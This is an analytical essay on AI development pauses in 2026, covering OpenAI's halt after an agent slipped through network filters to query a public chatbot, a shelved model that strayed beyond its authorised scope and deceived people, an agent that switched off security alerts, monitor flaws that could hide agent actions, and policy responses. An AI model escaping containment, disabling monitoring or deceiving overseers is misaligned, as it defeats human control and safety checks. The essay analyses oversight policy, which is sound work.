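On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

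OpenAI responded much more broadly than in August, suspending training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that it also abandoned the training run of the model involved, although the scoring had correctly penalised the behaviour.

OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* takes that figure from OpenAI, which seems to have counted from 20 September. But the company stopped only the affected run that day. It decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so it may have lasted as little as six days.

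OpenAI used the pause to let teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the outside world, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company fixed them and is now training its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards good enough.

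This is encouraging about what a short pause can achieve, but less so about the August pause. The September escape happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new August controls. The company believed those controls were sufficient, and no outside inspector could have kept the run on hold.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

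### A cancelled release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Engadget article *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* adds that the model reportedly deceived people more than its predecessors did.

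Just afterwards, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same generation, so it was willing to give up one product but not to stop releasing new ones. Sol also had problems. On 3 October, an agent running on it switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while doing a task for an employee.

Cancelling a release protects customers and the people they might harm. But the model still exists on the developer's servers, and cancelling its release does not by itself stop the developer from using it to write code or run experiments. In the earlier two-route example, route A may remain almost as short as before.

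### An order from the government

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, the broadcaster DW reported, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

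The government can therefore use existing export controls to act against a particular model within days, which is a stronger power than any in the state laws. But the order restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic's American staff could go on training new ones. It is unclear whether export controls could stop a training run that involves only Americans on American soil. A lawsuit such as California's might lead a court to order a halt, though probably not within two weeks. Some members of Congress wanted to create a more direct power through an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but it was still only a proposal in August (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

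So no outside body clearly had the power to impose the pauses of August and September, or to make them last longer.

### Reasons not to stop

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause the training of powerful models if it could not make them safe. Semafor and the newsletter *Transformer* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead.

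Anthropic paused some training a few months later anyway, but that summer pause was short and partial, so the company gave up little. The promise would have mattered in a harder case, for example if the company had found that its best model was dangerous and would take a year to fix while a competitor was three months behind. No developer faced such a case in 2026, so the year's pauses don't show what one would do.

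President Trump made it less likely that the government would slow all AI developers at once. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. A few days later he signed the White House accord with six companies, but it is voluntary.

Developers also continued with their own plans. Early in September, soon after restarting its largest run, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

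### Attempts to slow down together

A developer that fears losing its lead has less reason to object to a pause that also binds its competitors. More than 1,100 employees had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched. Employees have some leverage because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace and can move to a competitor, but signing a letter is a much weaker threat than striking or resigning.

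On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right".

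Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to the news site ETV Bharat. He cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is reasonable if every developer can recognise a dangerous model and is willing to hold it back. The September escape at OpenAI is evidence that not every developer can recognise one, since the company had just spent weeks improving its controls.

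Evaluators inside the companies could confirm that a training run had really stopped, which would help with the problem that Anthropic's unannounced pause illustrates. The trial review at OpenAI suggests that they could also find flaws the company had missed. They would do less to slow development unless they could also order a run to stop, or at least publish their objections.

The second step, coordination on speed, faces a legal obstacle because competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. Altman's support for Amodei's call has already contributed to an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. Even if the companies win, the suit will give their lawyers a reason to advise against any agreement that sets dates or computing limits. A government could remove the obstacle by imposing the slowdown itself or by exempting safety agreements from competition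 law, but a president who opposes slowing AI development is unlikely to propose either.

### Why the developers stopped

The best-supported explanation for the pauses is fear of another incident. Each pause in training came after agents had crossed a limit, and the developers resumed most of the work once they thought they had closed the gap. OpenAI disputed part of this account, stressing that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack but part of a wider tightening of standards as models improved (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The early findings about Astra support OpenAI's claim, because Astra had no part in the attack.

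Legal risk probably also influenced the companies, though mostly through action they expected. The Senate began investigating OpenAI in September, after the August pause, and California did not sue until November, when all the training pauses were over.

The influence of customers is harder to separate from other influences. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that wants to sell agents to businesses cannot send many such messages before its customers start to worry. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A planned share sale makes both a scandal and a late product more expensive, so it could push a company either to pause or to continue.

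All these pressures depend heavily on people noticing accidents. The agents of 2026 left many traces, and the monitors caught the September escape within minutes. With the systems in Yudkowsky's concealment argument, the developer would notice no such accident and so would have no similar reason to pause.

### Did progress slow down?

A rough check using the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no visible slowdown. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's estimates of the recent trend are 14 to 15 points a year.

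However, the index could hardly have shown one, because an ordinary error in a model's score could hide the whole effect of the August pause. At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress amount to 0.6 points. Two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points on the score of one older model, OpenAI's o1. If Astra had appeared two weeks earlier with the same score, the rate since GPT-5 would have been 16.4 points a year instead of 15.8. If it had appeared on the same day but scored one point less, the rate would have been 14.9.

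The timing is also wrong for testing whether the pauses slowed progress. The large run that OpenAI held until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the hold could not have affected the score of the version released in September. The September pause came even later. A cancelled model may never receive a public score, in which case the index would show slower progress even if the developer had an equally capable model for internal use. Nobody knows how fast the index would have risen without the pauses. If AI was speeding up research, an unchanged trend could hide some delay.

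Scores from the models of 2027 will be more informative, but they will also reflect changes in chips, staff and methods. The companies' own records would be better evidence. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the delays.

OpenAI's figures for monitoring allow a rough estimate of one lasting slowdown. The laboratory now runs automatic monitors on its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work needs. If such work takes up half of the computing power in research, the laboratory can do about 9 percent less research computing with the same chips. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, research slows by just under 5 percent, or about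 17 days a year. Monitoring all research computing would raise the loss to about a month a year.

On these assumptions, OpenAI loses more time to monitoring in the first year than it lost to the two-week pause, and it keeps losing time every year after that. The monitoring is also useful, since it caught the September escape. At present OpenAI could reduce the monitoring if it became too burdensome, but in its newsletter it has asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing, which would impose a similar burden on its competitors.
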